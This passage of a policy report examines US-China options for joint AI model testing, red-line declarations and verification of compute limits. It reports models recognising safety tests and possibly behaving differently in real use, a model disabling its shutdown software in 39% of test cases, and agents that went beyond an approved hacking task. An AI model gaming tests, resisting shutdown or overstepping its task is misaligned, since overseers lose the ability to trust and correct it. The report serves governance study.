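Singer would similarly let the two sides discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but not how its members get a model to disclose sensitive data. He would also keep specialist knowledge in fields such as biology out of the talks.

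Both sides could use ExploitBench without revealing secrets, because the software flaws it uses are already public. But Max Fenkell of Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for CAISI, told FedScoop that governments need questions the models have never seen, because developers can tune their models to a public test. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what a private test can add. The model scored 90% on a public set of science questions, almost level with the American model Opus 4.6 at 91%. On an unpublished programming test, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus.

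If each side keeps its tasks secret, they need another way to tell whether their tests are equally hard. CAISI's scoring method suggests one. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

American and Chinese testers could compare models' scores without showing each other their secret tasks. Each side would run its own tasks on the same downloaded models, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and the results would show how hard each set of tasks was. Both sides could then report scores on a common scale like the one CAISI used to put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On that scale, DeepSeek would succeed half the time on a task with a difficulty of 800, and GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. This works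 only if both sets of tasks measure roughly the same skill. A model that is good at attacking browsers may be poor at attacking power stations, and a single scale would hide the difference.

### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

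In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing testing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, and that Fangcun warned the model might behave differently in normal use.

A good test result is weak evidence that a model is safe. The model may behave well because it has recognised the test and then behave badly in real use, or it may hide a dangerous ability. A bad result deserves more attention, although a model that treats the scenario as fiction may do things it would not do in real use.

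Cooperation could make the problem worse, because if both countries published the format of a shared test, developers could train models to recognise it, on purpose or by accident. The two sides would have to vary the tasks and disguise them as ordinary work. Open weights help because testers can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it to see whether hidden abilities emerge. A Chinese team with only a user account could do neither with a closed American model.

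Some behaviour may appear only under conditions nobody thought to test. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security. A standard programming test would not include such prompts. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models could differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A shared test is unlikely to satisfy American politicians who have that worry, though it could still reveal other dangers.

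### How hard the testers try

A model's score also depends on the testers' effort and the instructions they give it. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On ExploitBench, the same model scored 21% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in its joint report with AISI two weeks later. In Fangcun's tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was warned that shutdown was near, and in 39% of cases it disabled the software meant to shut it down. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

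Different equipment can even change which country's models score higher. In November the Israeli company A Security connected seven models to its own system of four cooperating agents and had them look for flaws planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. This is compatible with the British and American results, because A Security used different models and easier targets than Chrome. But a government that wanted to portray its rival's models as more or less dangerous than its own could find a respectable test to support either claim.

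A test therefore shows the least a model can do, and better testers may get more out of it. This is a serious weakness in parallel testing, because a government that wants a low score for its own model can get one without lying, by making less effort. Fixed budgets and a common protocol would help. Each team could also show that it had set the model up properly by first reproducing a known result, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's published science scores.

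Neither side will use its best testing techniques in front of the other, though, because those techniques also make models more capable, so shared results will probably understate the danger. Both governments should believe a joint test that finds a model can take over a company network, but if the model fails, they learn only that it failed with the methods both sides were willing to reveal.

### Where the two sides could start

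A sensible first project would be for both teams to test the same Chinese open-weight model, without sharing their private tasks, and then explain any difference between their scores. Cheating would be hard because each team could rerun the other's public tests. The American side would not have to open a closed model. CAISI would still need enough money and permission to work with a Chinese institute. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing programme that regularly covered Chinese models.

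Tractability is close to high for comparing methods, medium for parallel testing, and low for joint examination. For cross-testing, it depends on the direction, since Americans can already test Chinese open-weight models but Chinese testers would need American companies to change their policies. Verifiability is high when both sides can download the model and low when only one can run it. The impact would be low if officials only compared methods. It could reach medium if testers found a dangerous ability before release and the developer had to act on the finding, but neither CAISI nor Shanghai AI Laboratory can require a developer to do so.

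## What would a joint declaration of red lines achieve?

In a joint declaration of red lines, the United States and China would make a promise about what their AI systems will do, a step that sharing information and comparing tests do not require. The two presidents would name things that must never happen, and each would rely on the other to prevent them at home.

Red lines can restrict use, behaviour or capability. A line on use forbids people to do certain things with AI, such as letting it decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A line on behaviour concerns what a system does by itself, such as copying itself to new computers without approval. A line on capability forbids a model that can do something dangerous unless its developer has a particular safeguard in place. OpenAI set itself such a line for cyber attacks. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025, quotes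 the company's promise to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of skill until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Governments can comply with a red line on how AI is used by giving orders to their own officials, but red lines on AI behaviour and capability mostly bind companies. A red line on capability also takes effect earliest, because testers can find a dangerous capability before it harms anyone.

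A good red line is one that both countries can define, that neither can cross undetected, and that neither loses much by observing. If they can't define the line, each will accuse the other of crossing it. If a breach could go undetected, a government that keeps its word may still suspect that the other doesn't. And if a government gives up a lot by observing the line, it will eventually be tempted to cross it.

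### The nuclear and military statements

In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but that wording is too vague for either country to break.

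The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is fairly well defined. Both governments know what a nuclear weapon is and what it means to use one, although they did not define "control". Both sides also put the statement in writing, as Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. Keeping the commitment requires giving up almost nothing. The Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was broader than the Lima statement because it also covered the information a president receives. Breaches of the commitment would be very hard to see, because neither country lets the other look inside its command system. A breach might become visible only after a launch.

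Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) ranks the statement as the most significant result of otherwise modest talks. That seems fair, although the two presidents ruled out something that neither was known to be planning. The statement is mainly useful as a starting point for harder questions, such as whether AI may judge if an incoming attack is real. The Global Call treats the two countries as having already agreed to also keep AI out of "critical command-and-control decisions", which is more than the presidents affirmed.

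The November 2026 understanding on military decisions does worse. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave three versions of it, and VOA notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's Czech-language report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. The rule would constrain armies heavily if every strike needed its own approval, but hardly at all if one approval were enough, because somebody always orders an operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. Washington announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to Frudd.

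The two armed forces define autonomous weapons differently. A Pentagon directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In a 2018 position paper for United Nations talks, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind, one of which was that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A drone that picks its own targets but obeys an order to return would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but probably not under China's.

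A breach would also rarely be visible, because the wreckage of a truck doesn't show whether a person chose it as a target. Liao worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions must stay with people, which the understanding doesn't yet do.

### The scientists' red lines

Scientists from China and the West have gone further than their governments. Wasil and Durgin report that at the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Britain in October 2023, these scientists recommended red lines that, if crossed, would require immediately shutting down an AI system and all its copies.

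In Beijing the following March they named five lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the means to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and take part;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
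- be able to carry out cyber attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

There were 24 signatories, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying. The scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the American research group FAR.AI. That enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything, but it was a better reception than the subject got in Geneva two months later, when Chinese delegates dismissed it as academic.

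The table applies the three tests to these lines and to the governments' two statements. The judgements are rough.

| Red line | Can both sides define it? | Would a breach show? | What would keeping it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear use | Mostly, though "control" is vague | Hardly ever before a launch | Almost nothing |
| Humans take part in military decisions | Not yet | Rarely | Little or a lot, depending on the definition |
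| No unapproved copying | Yes | Yes if copies spread abroad, not if they stay in a laboratory | Little |
| No unapproved self-improvement | Poorly, since AI already helps to write AI software | Rarely | A lot, if it slows research |
| No undue power seeking | No, because of "unduly" | Sometimes | Little |
| No substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Only with an agreed test | Often for released models, rarely for secret ones | Some, especially for developers who publish weights |
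| No ability to carry out serious cyber attacks alone | Yes, if they agree on a level of harm | An attack would, but the ability might not | A lot, because both governments want the skill |
| No consistent deception of designers | Poorly | Rarely, since the deception would hide it | Little |

Three of the five lines forbid an ability, not just an act. This matters a great deal for cyber attacks, because the best American models have already taken over a simulated company network without human help. A strict reader could say that those models have crossed the line. If the line forbade only actual attacks, they would not have crossed it in that test.

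OpenAI's agents came closer to crossing the red line when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether they crossed it depends on how much harm counts as "equivalent" to a serious financial loss, and the scientists gave no figure. The scientists did not expect the wording to be enough, so they also called for governments to register large models and training runs, for developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines, and for countries to admit foreign AI products only if an international audit found the rules in the producer's home country adequate.

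Later meetings worked on enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that developers show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the Beijing lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says an international body could in time set standards for checking how each country applies this requirement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the Venice group also proposed emergency agreements under which national safety authorities would meet and commit to measures such as model registration. The scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025. The Venice proposals use national regulators as far as possible, which suits two governments that would not accept foreign inspectors. But the United States has no regulator with the power over AI companies that these proposals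 require.

### The Global Call and the end-2026 deadline

The Global Call took the idea to the United Nations in September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which run the Call, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao and the company Z.ai.

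The campaign gives examples of red lines on how AI is used and how it behaves, such as nuclear launch and self-replication, but does not endorse any of them because it wants scientists and diplomats to define them. Without specific lines, the campaign's statement is easier to sign, but it is also harder for a signatory to break. Z.ai signed it, yet in CAISI's tests its GLM-5.2 model did not refuse to build working cyber attacks when a request had no openly malicious purpose. This broke no promise, because signing had not committed Z.ai to any particular safeguard.

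For enforcement, the campaign wants a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its timetable was more modest than its headline demand, since by the end of 2026 it hoped only for a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers launching them. A treaty would have come later.

In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that each workshop arrived at the same six dangers:

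- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber attacks;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- harm to children.

They take this as a sign of convergence, though people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to agree on more than governments would. They list Britain, Brazil, India and Japan among the governments represented, but not the United States or China.

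The campaign had also hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, would produce a list of verifiable red lines. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the meeting attracted representatives of 170 countries and more than 1,500 written submissions, but it mentions no such list. The next dialogue is due in New York in 2027. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations vie to shape* (2026). Two weeks later, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

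That makes a global agreement by the deadline very unlikely, but a bilateral one is still possible, such as the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after Shenzhen. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. If the guardrails follow the pattern of earlier summits, they will be a short text with no way to check compliance, which is less than either the scientists or the campaign asked for.

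### Is a promise without checks worth anything?

Supporters of an unverified declaration can argue that it gives both countries a shared definition of the red lines, gives officials at home something to enforce, and makes an open breach more damaging to the country that commits it. If so, breaches should become rarer even without inspections. The obvious objection is that governments can easily make promises they don't intend to keep, and it applies differently to each of these three claims.

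A joint declaration could help the two governments agree on what each red line means. To write one down, negotiators have to find out what the other side means by its words, and later officials can start from the agreed text. But two governments can also sign the same sentence because it hides their disagreement. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University shows how hard it is to reach real agreement on meaning. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the two teams compared terms such as "autonomy" and "autonomous weapons systems" without trying to agree on a shared definition. A year later they exchanged definitions of nine AI risks, and again each side wrote its own, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

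Small differences between such definitions can decide what a promise covers. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines a "weapon" as a device for attack or defence that directly kills, destroys or protects, while "weapons and equipment" also includes related technical equipment that supports combat. Software that recommends targets might therefore fall outside a promise about autonomous weapons but inside one about autonomous weapons and equipment. A declaration fixes a shared meaning only if specialists have settled such definitions before the presidents agree on its wording.

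The premise about officials at home is stronger, at least in principle. China's standards committee already tells AI providers to be cautious with models that can replicate themselves, and a promise by Xi could help regulators turn that advice into a ban. Frudd reports that US Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the military's use of AI. Congress has not passed them, but Kelly could now tell colleagues that the president has accepted the principle.

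A sceptic would reply that officials enforce laws and orders, not promises made in communiqués or television interviews. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reported that Trump wrote before the September summit, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. But prosecutors need a law to charge someone under. Officials could therefore enforce a declaration only if somebody turned it into a domestic rule. One early sign of this will be whether the Pentagon gives the new Autonomous Warfare Command orders about human approval that it would not otherwise have given.

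If a government openly breaks a declaration it has signed, it can no longer claim that the conduct is normal, and its rival can use the text to rally allies. A secret breach has no such consequences until somebody finds out, and even then the government can deny it. Two earlier promises show how much secrecy matters.

### Cyber theft and biological weapons

In September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop ordinary espionage. The promise made this long-standing American distinction a shared one, and within two months the Group of 20, which includes China, had adopted it.

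Intrusions did fall after early 2013. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or supported its interests, and counted about 60 active break-ins a month in early 2013 but fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, however, more than a year before the promise. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 the White House signalled that it was preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising his armed forces and may have wanted tighter control over their hackers. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. It also noted that some groups kept breaking into companies after September 2015.

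The promise may have helped to keep the numbers down, but threats and Chinese politics were probably much of the reason. The promise didn't last. In 2018, after a trade war had begun, a senior National Security Agency official said that China was violating the agreement. That December the United States charged two more alleged hackers, and American and British officials cited China's broken commitments. The agreement made it easier to condemn China with allies, which fits the premise that breaking a declared commitment has consequences, but the condemnation did not end the hacking.

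The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a much worse precedent. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no inspectors check that they comply. The Soviet Union signed at once and was one of the treaty's three depositary governments. Soon afterwards it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

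In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for more than a decade. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

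None of the three premises prevented the Soviet weapons programme. The treaty allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, so a weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine laboratory. The Soviet officials who might have enforced the treaty were running the programme. An open breach would have had serious consequences, so they kept it secret. Superiors told Soviet scientists that the Americans were cheating too. Washington had ended its own programme in 1969, but without inspections nobody could show the scientists that.

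The convention had some value, since almost every country has joined and no government now claims a right to biological weapons. But breaches were harder to notice than breaches of the 2015 cyber commitment. The victims of cyber theft were foreign companies with security firms watching their networks, whereas the Soviet programme had no foreign victims. A promise that AI agents will not attack the other country's computers resembles the cyber commitment, but a promise not to build a self-improving model inside a guarded laboratory is closer to the convention, so a declaration alone probably isn't enough for it.

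### From a slogan to a clause

Xi said in Washington and again in Shenzhen that AI must remain under human control. Trump has not objected, and nobody could, because the sentence doesn't settle which AI, what control consists of, or how anyone would know that it had failed. A usable clause has to settle all of this. Since foreign victims make a breach visible, an invented clause might start with agents that can reach other people's computers:

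> A developer may run an AI agent that can act on outside computers only if a named employee has approved its task and can stop the agent. If the other government reports that such an agent has entered computers on its territory without permission, the developer must stop every copy within 24 hours. Any further activity by the agent there is a breach.

The red line covers any agent that a developer runs and that can act on outside computers. It requires a named person's approval and the ability to stop the agent. The victim can observe a breach because its engineers can see whether the intrusion continues after the deadline. A first intrusion is not a breach, so a company that reports an accident and ends it does not put its government in breach.

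In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had approved a hacking test, so it would have formally satisfied the rule about approval even though the agents went far beyond their task. In the invented case of the Chinese hospital group, if Beijing had sent its report on 12 July, OpenAI would have had until 13 July to stop agents that it did not recognise as its own until 20 July. The clause counts the deadline from the report because a dishonest company could otherwise delay identifying its agent. This strict deadline also gives developers a reason to keep records that let them trace an agent within a day.

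The next table sets out where the governments would probably part ways, judging from their present policies.

| Part of the clause | Washington's likely objection | Beijing's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that a developer runs | Downloaded copies of Chinese open-weight models would be exempt | American intelligence agencies would be exempt and might work through companies |
| Approval by a named employee who can stop the agent | No federal law obliges a company to appoint one | Foreign officials might ask for the records, and so learn what Chinese laboratories are testing |
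| A stop within 24 hours of a report | A false report could interrupt an American company's service | A report would show Washington which intrusions China can detect |

The hardest question to settle would be whether the clause covers open-weight models. A developer cannot stop copies that others have downloaded, so covering these models would in effect forbid Chinese companies from publishing their strongest agents, and Beijing would almost certainly refuse. But if the clause exempted open-weight models, Washington would be accepting a rule that binds American companies, which mostly run their models themselves, much more tightly than Chinese ones.

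Intelligence agencies would be easier to deal with, because neither government wants to give up espionage and both would accept a declaration that doesn't mention it. Either government could then excuse a runaway AI agent as a state operation, but it would have to admit to the operation.

The American government also can't promise what its companies will do. It could ask them to accept the rule voluntarily, as they accepted the White House accord in September, or make it a condition of federal contracts. Either would be weaker than an order from a Chinese regulator. Beijing might reasonably doubt the American commitment until Congress passes a law.

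The slogan is therefore highly tractable, since both governments could repeat it tomorrow. Its verifiability is low because nobody could say what would count as a breach, and its impact would also be low. The clause has only medium tractability. Its verifiability is also medium, because the victim would see an intrusion continue but might struggle to prove whose agent was responsible. Its impact could be medium, since it would contain runaway agents that a company still operates, but not copies that have escaped the company's control.

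## How could each side check that the other keeps its word?

A country attacked by an AI agent can see the intrusion on its own computers, but it cannot see what a laboratory in the other country is training. Checking a promise about training would therefore take inspectors, sensors or spies. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this need for monitoring is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise without revealing so much that a rival could use the findings against it, and sometimes no inspection can do both.

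A government may resist inspections even after it has halted its weapons programmes if they would also help its enemies attack it, as happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain that a thorough inspection would have covered Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons laboratory, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in those palaces, and the same office protected him. The CIA was supporting plots to overthrow him and had already placed agents on inspection teams, so proving that he had no weapons would have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took his refusal as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion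 of 2003.

Secrets are even easier to steal from a data centre than from a missile site. China could prove that a data centre was not training a forbidden model by letting American inspectors read the code, the training data and the model's parameters, but an inspector who copied the parameters would have the model itself. The site's location is less sensitive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although this made the bases easier to target.

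A well-chosen measurement can ease the dilemma. Inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to tell different types of missile apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the detector they used, which identified a missile by the neutrons it gave off and hardly disrupted work at the base. No instrument can similarly measure whether an AI system will do harm, so most proposals for AI rely on checking something physical, above all the chips.

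How good the checking must be depends on what a cheater could gain. Coe and Vaynman express this as an inequality. Leaving out their discount for future benefits, an agreement without inspectors can hold if

[s + d(1 − s)] × B ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. B is the most the agreement can offer the would-be cheater, G is what success would be worth to it, and c is the cost of trying. With invented values of 10% for s, 10 for B, 50 for G and 1 for c, the rival needs a one-in-three chance of detecting the effort in each period to deter it. If success were worth 100, the rival would need an 89% chance, and above 110 even certain detection would not be enough. A government that expects a secret lead in AI to be decisive will therefore demand far better checks than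 one that expects a modest advantage.

### What a rival can see from outside

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors might have checked the factories, but Britain feared that they would also discover how low its military stocks had fallen. Like the battleship limits, most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could count by its own means.

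Large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to miss. But it is difficult to tell from outside what their chips are doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

Chips are easiest to count when they are new. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record nearly every new chip, though they would need Beijing's consent to count those made in China.

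Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but the large data centres in its catalogue hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Power use alone cannot identify a data centre, because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), so a utility's records can narrow a search but not finish it. Each side can also search satellite images for cooling towers, which few buildings of 2,000 square metres have. In one test, a program analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below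 it.

Large projects also need many people, any of whom might disclose a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. This source of evidence will shrink if AI systems take over more of the engineering, although people would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

### Six layers of checks

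To verify a rule on large-scale AI, Baker and colleagues would check four things: that developers did the work they declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no data centre is hidden. A cheater will choose the breach least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching each of the first three kinds of breach but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the whole system would be about 40% reliable.

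Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. They compare the layers' readiness by what remains to be built, not in years.

| Layer | What it could detect | How intrusive it is | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips, which sign a record of the work done | False declarations and undeclared work | Very, though encryption could hide the contents; designers may have to reveal parts of the chip | Basic versions exist but are probably hackable; secure ones may mean replacing millions of chips |
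| Network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Very, since foreign-approved devices read traffic inside the data centre | Needs new devices and analysis; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat or electromagnetic signals | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Moderately, since the sensors don't read data, but inspectors also need to re-run some of the work | Simple sensors may do, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
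| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that employees know about | Moderately, since foreign officials would meet staff regularly | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | Moderately, if both sides agree on the questions | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | Needs no consent, but the target regards it as hostile | In use now |

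Re-running part of the training is the most promising answer to the problem of secrets. A developer would save snapshots of its model throughout training. Inspectors would randomly choose some of the intervals between snapshots, repeat the training for each, and check whether they got the same result. If 5% of the intervals were false and each false one failed the test, inspectors who checked 50 intervals would have about a 92% chance of catching the developer. However, a developer might invent snapshots that pass, and researchers have not yet found a complete defence.

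The inspectors would re-run the computations on what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides guard. In an American inspection of a Chinese model, the Americans would supply and operate the computers so that China could not fake the result. China would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and search everyone who left. The cluster would receive the model and output little more than "pass" or "fail".

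Inspectors would then use sensors to check for undeclared work. If a site drew 42 MW and its declared training explained only 30 MW, they would ask what the other 12 MW was for. Estimates of how much power a given job should use are imprecise, so a developer could hide some work within the margin of error. This would matter more as dangerous models came to need less computing.

Features inside the chip would be more exact, but their security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high certification. The United States and China would also have to trust chips that the other had designed or could tamper with. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. External devices avoid some of these problems, though inspectors might need one for every chip. By comparison, Baker and colleagues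 record only $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading design.

The verification layers that are ready now depend on people, and are likely to be weakest when a government itself orders the breach. An engineer who finds that a company is deceiving both governments can report it and perhaps earn a reward. If the government is behind the project, the same report could count as treason. Officials could also choose a small, loyal staff and watch it closely. Even so, a cheater trying to defeat the technical checks would need more accomplices, such as chip designers, each of whom could leak.

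A country can also withdraw its consent to being checked. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which had elaborate checks, perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. Russia later suspended its part in a successor treaty, New START, alleging that the United States had not complied. An AI agreement would be safer if each side kept some monitoring methods that the other could not shut off.

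### Where the checks fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten sort verification methods by task. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most attention had gone to monitoring chips whose location is already known.

| Task | Main methods | How intrusive they are | Do they exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop known chips from breaking the rules | Resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, surprise visits, re-running declared work, cutting the power | Very | Inspectors and cameras do; reliable controls on chips mostly don't |
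| Bring every new chip under watch | Counts at factories, a register of chip locations, export controls | Moderately, since companies reveal their customers | Export controls do; a complete register doesn't |
| Find chips that are already hidden | Satellites, aircraft, power records, informants | Hardly for satellites; more for aircraft and power records | Yes, but they work poorly on small sites |

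Two of these tasks have a crude last resort. If inspectors cannot tell what known chips are doing, the owner can switch them off and let the inspectors confirm that they are off. If nobody can track new chips, the factories can stop making them. Finding hidden chips has no such fallback, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that task to fail first. They consider only technical feasibility and don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

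A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive and suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for wider AI agreements. Beijing would probably see such a trial as enforcement of export controls it opposes, so it might not trust the same equipment in a joint agreement.

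### How large is a forbidden training run?

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody may train a model with 10^26 FLOP or more, which lies within the range of published proposals. A developer who wanted to break the rule would need a certain number of chips for a certain time:

- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second on each chip = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
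- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 30,000 chips = about 96 days
- 30,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts = 42 MW

The calculation assumes a chip like the H100, which can do at most about 10^15 operations per second and reaches perhaps 40% of that in real training. The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip includes its share of the power for servers and cooling. The calculation also assumes that the chips run in one place without a break and that the developer needs no experiments or failed attempts beforehand. Newer chips that did twice as much work per watt would halve the power needed.

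Such a site would be hard to hide. It would use as much electricity as roughly 35,000 American homes and need large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $900 million, and people would have to buy, install and maintain them. A determined government might still manage to hide one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and 30,000 chips would be only 3% of the million or so that may be unaccounted for.

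The table below shows what changes if better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. Training in each row uses a tenth of the computing power in the row above.

| Training compute | Chips needed for 96 days | Power | How visible the site would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 300,000 | 420 MW | Very hard to hide, even with effort |
| 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 | 42 MW | Satellites should find it unless someone conceals it |
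| 10^25 FLOP | 3,000 | 4.2 MW | Below the size at which the satellite analysis worked |
| 10^24 FLOP | 300 | 0.42 MW | Its cooling would look like that of an ordinary commercial building |

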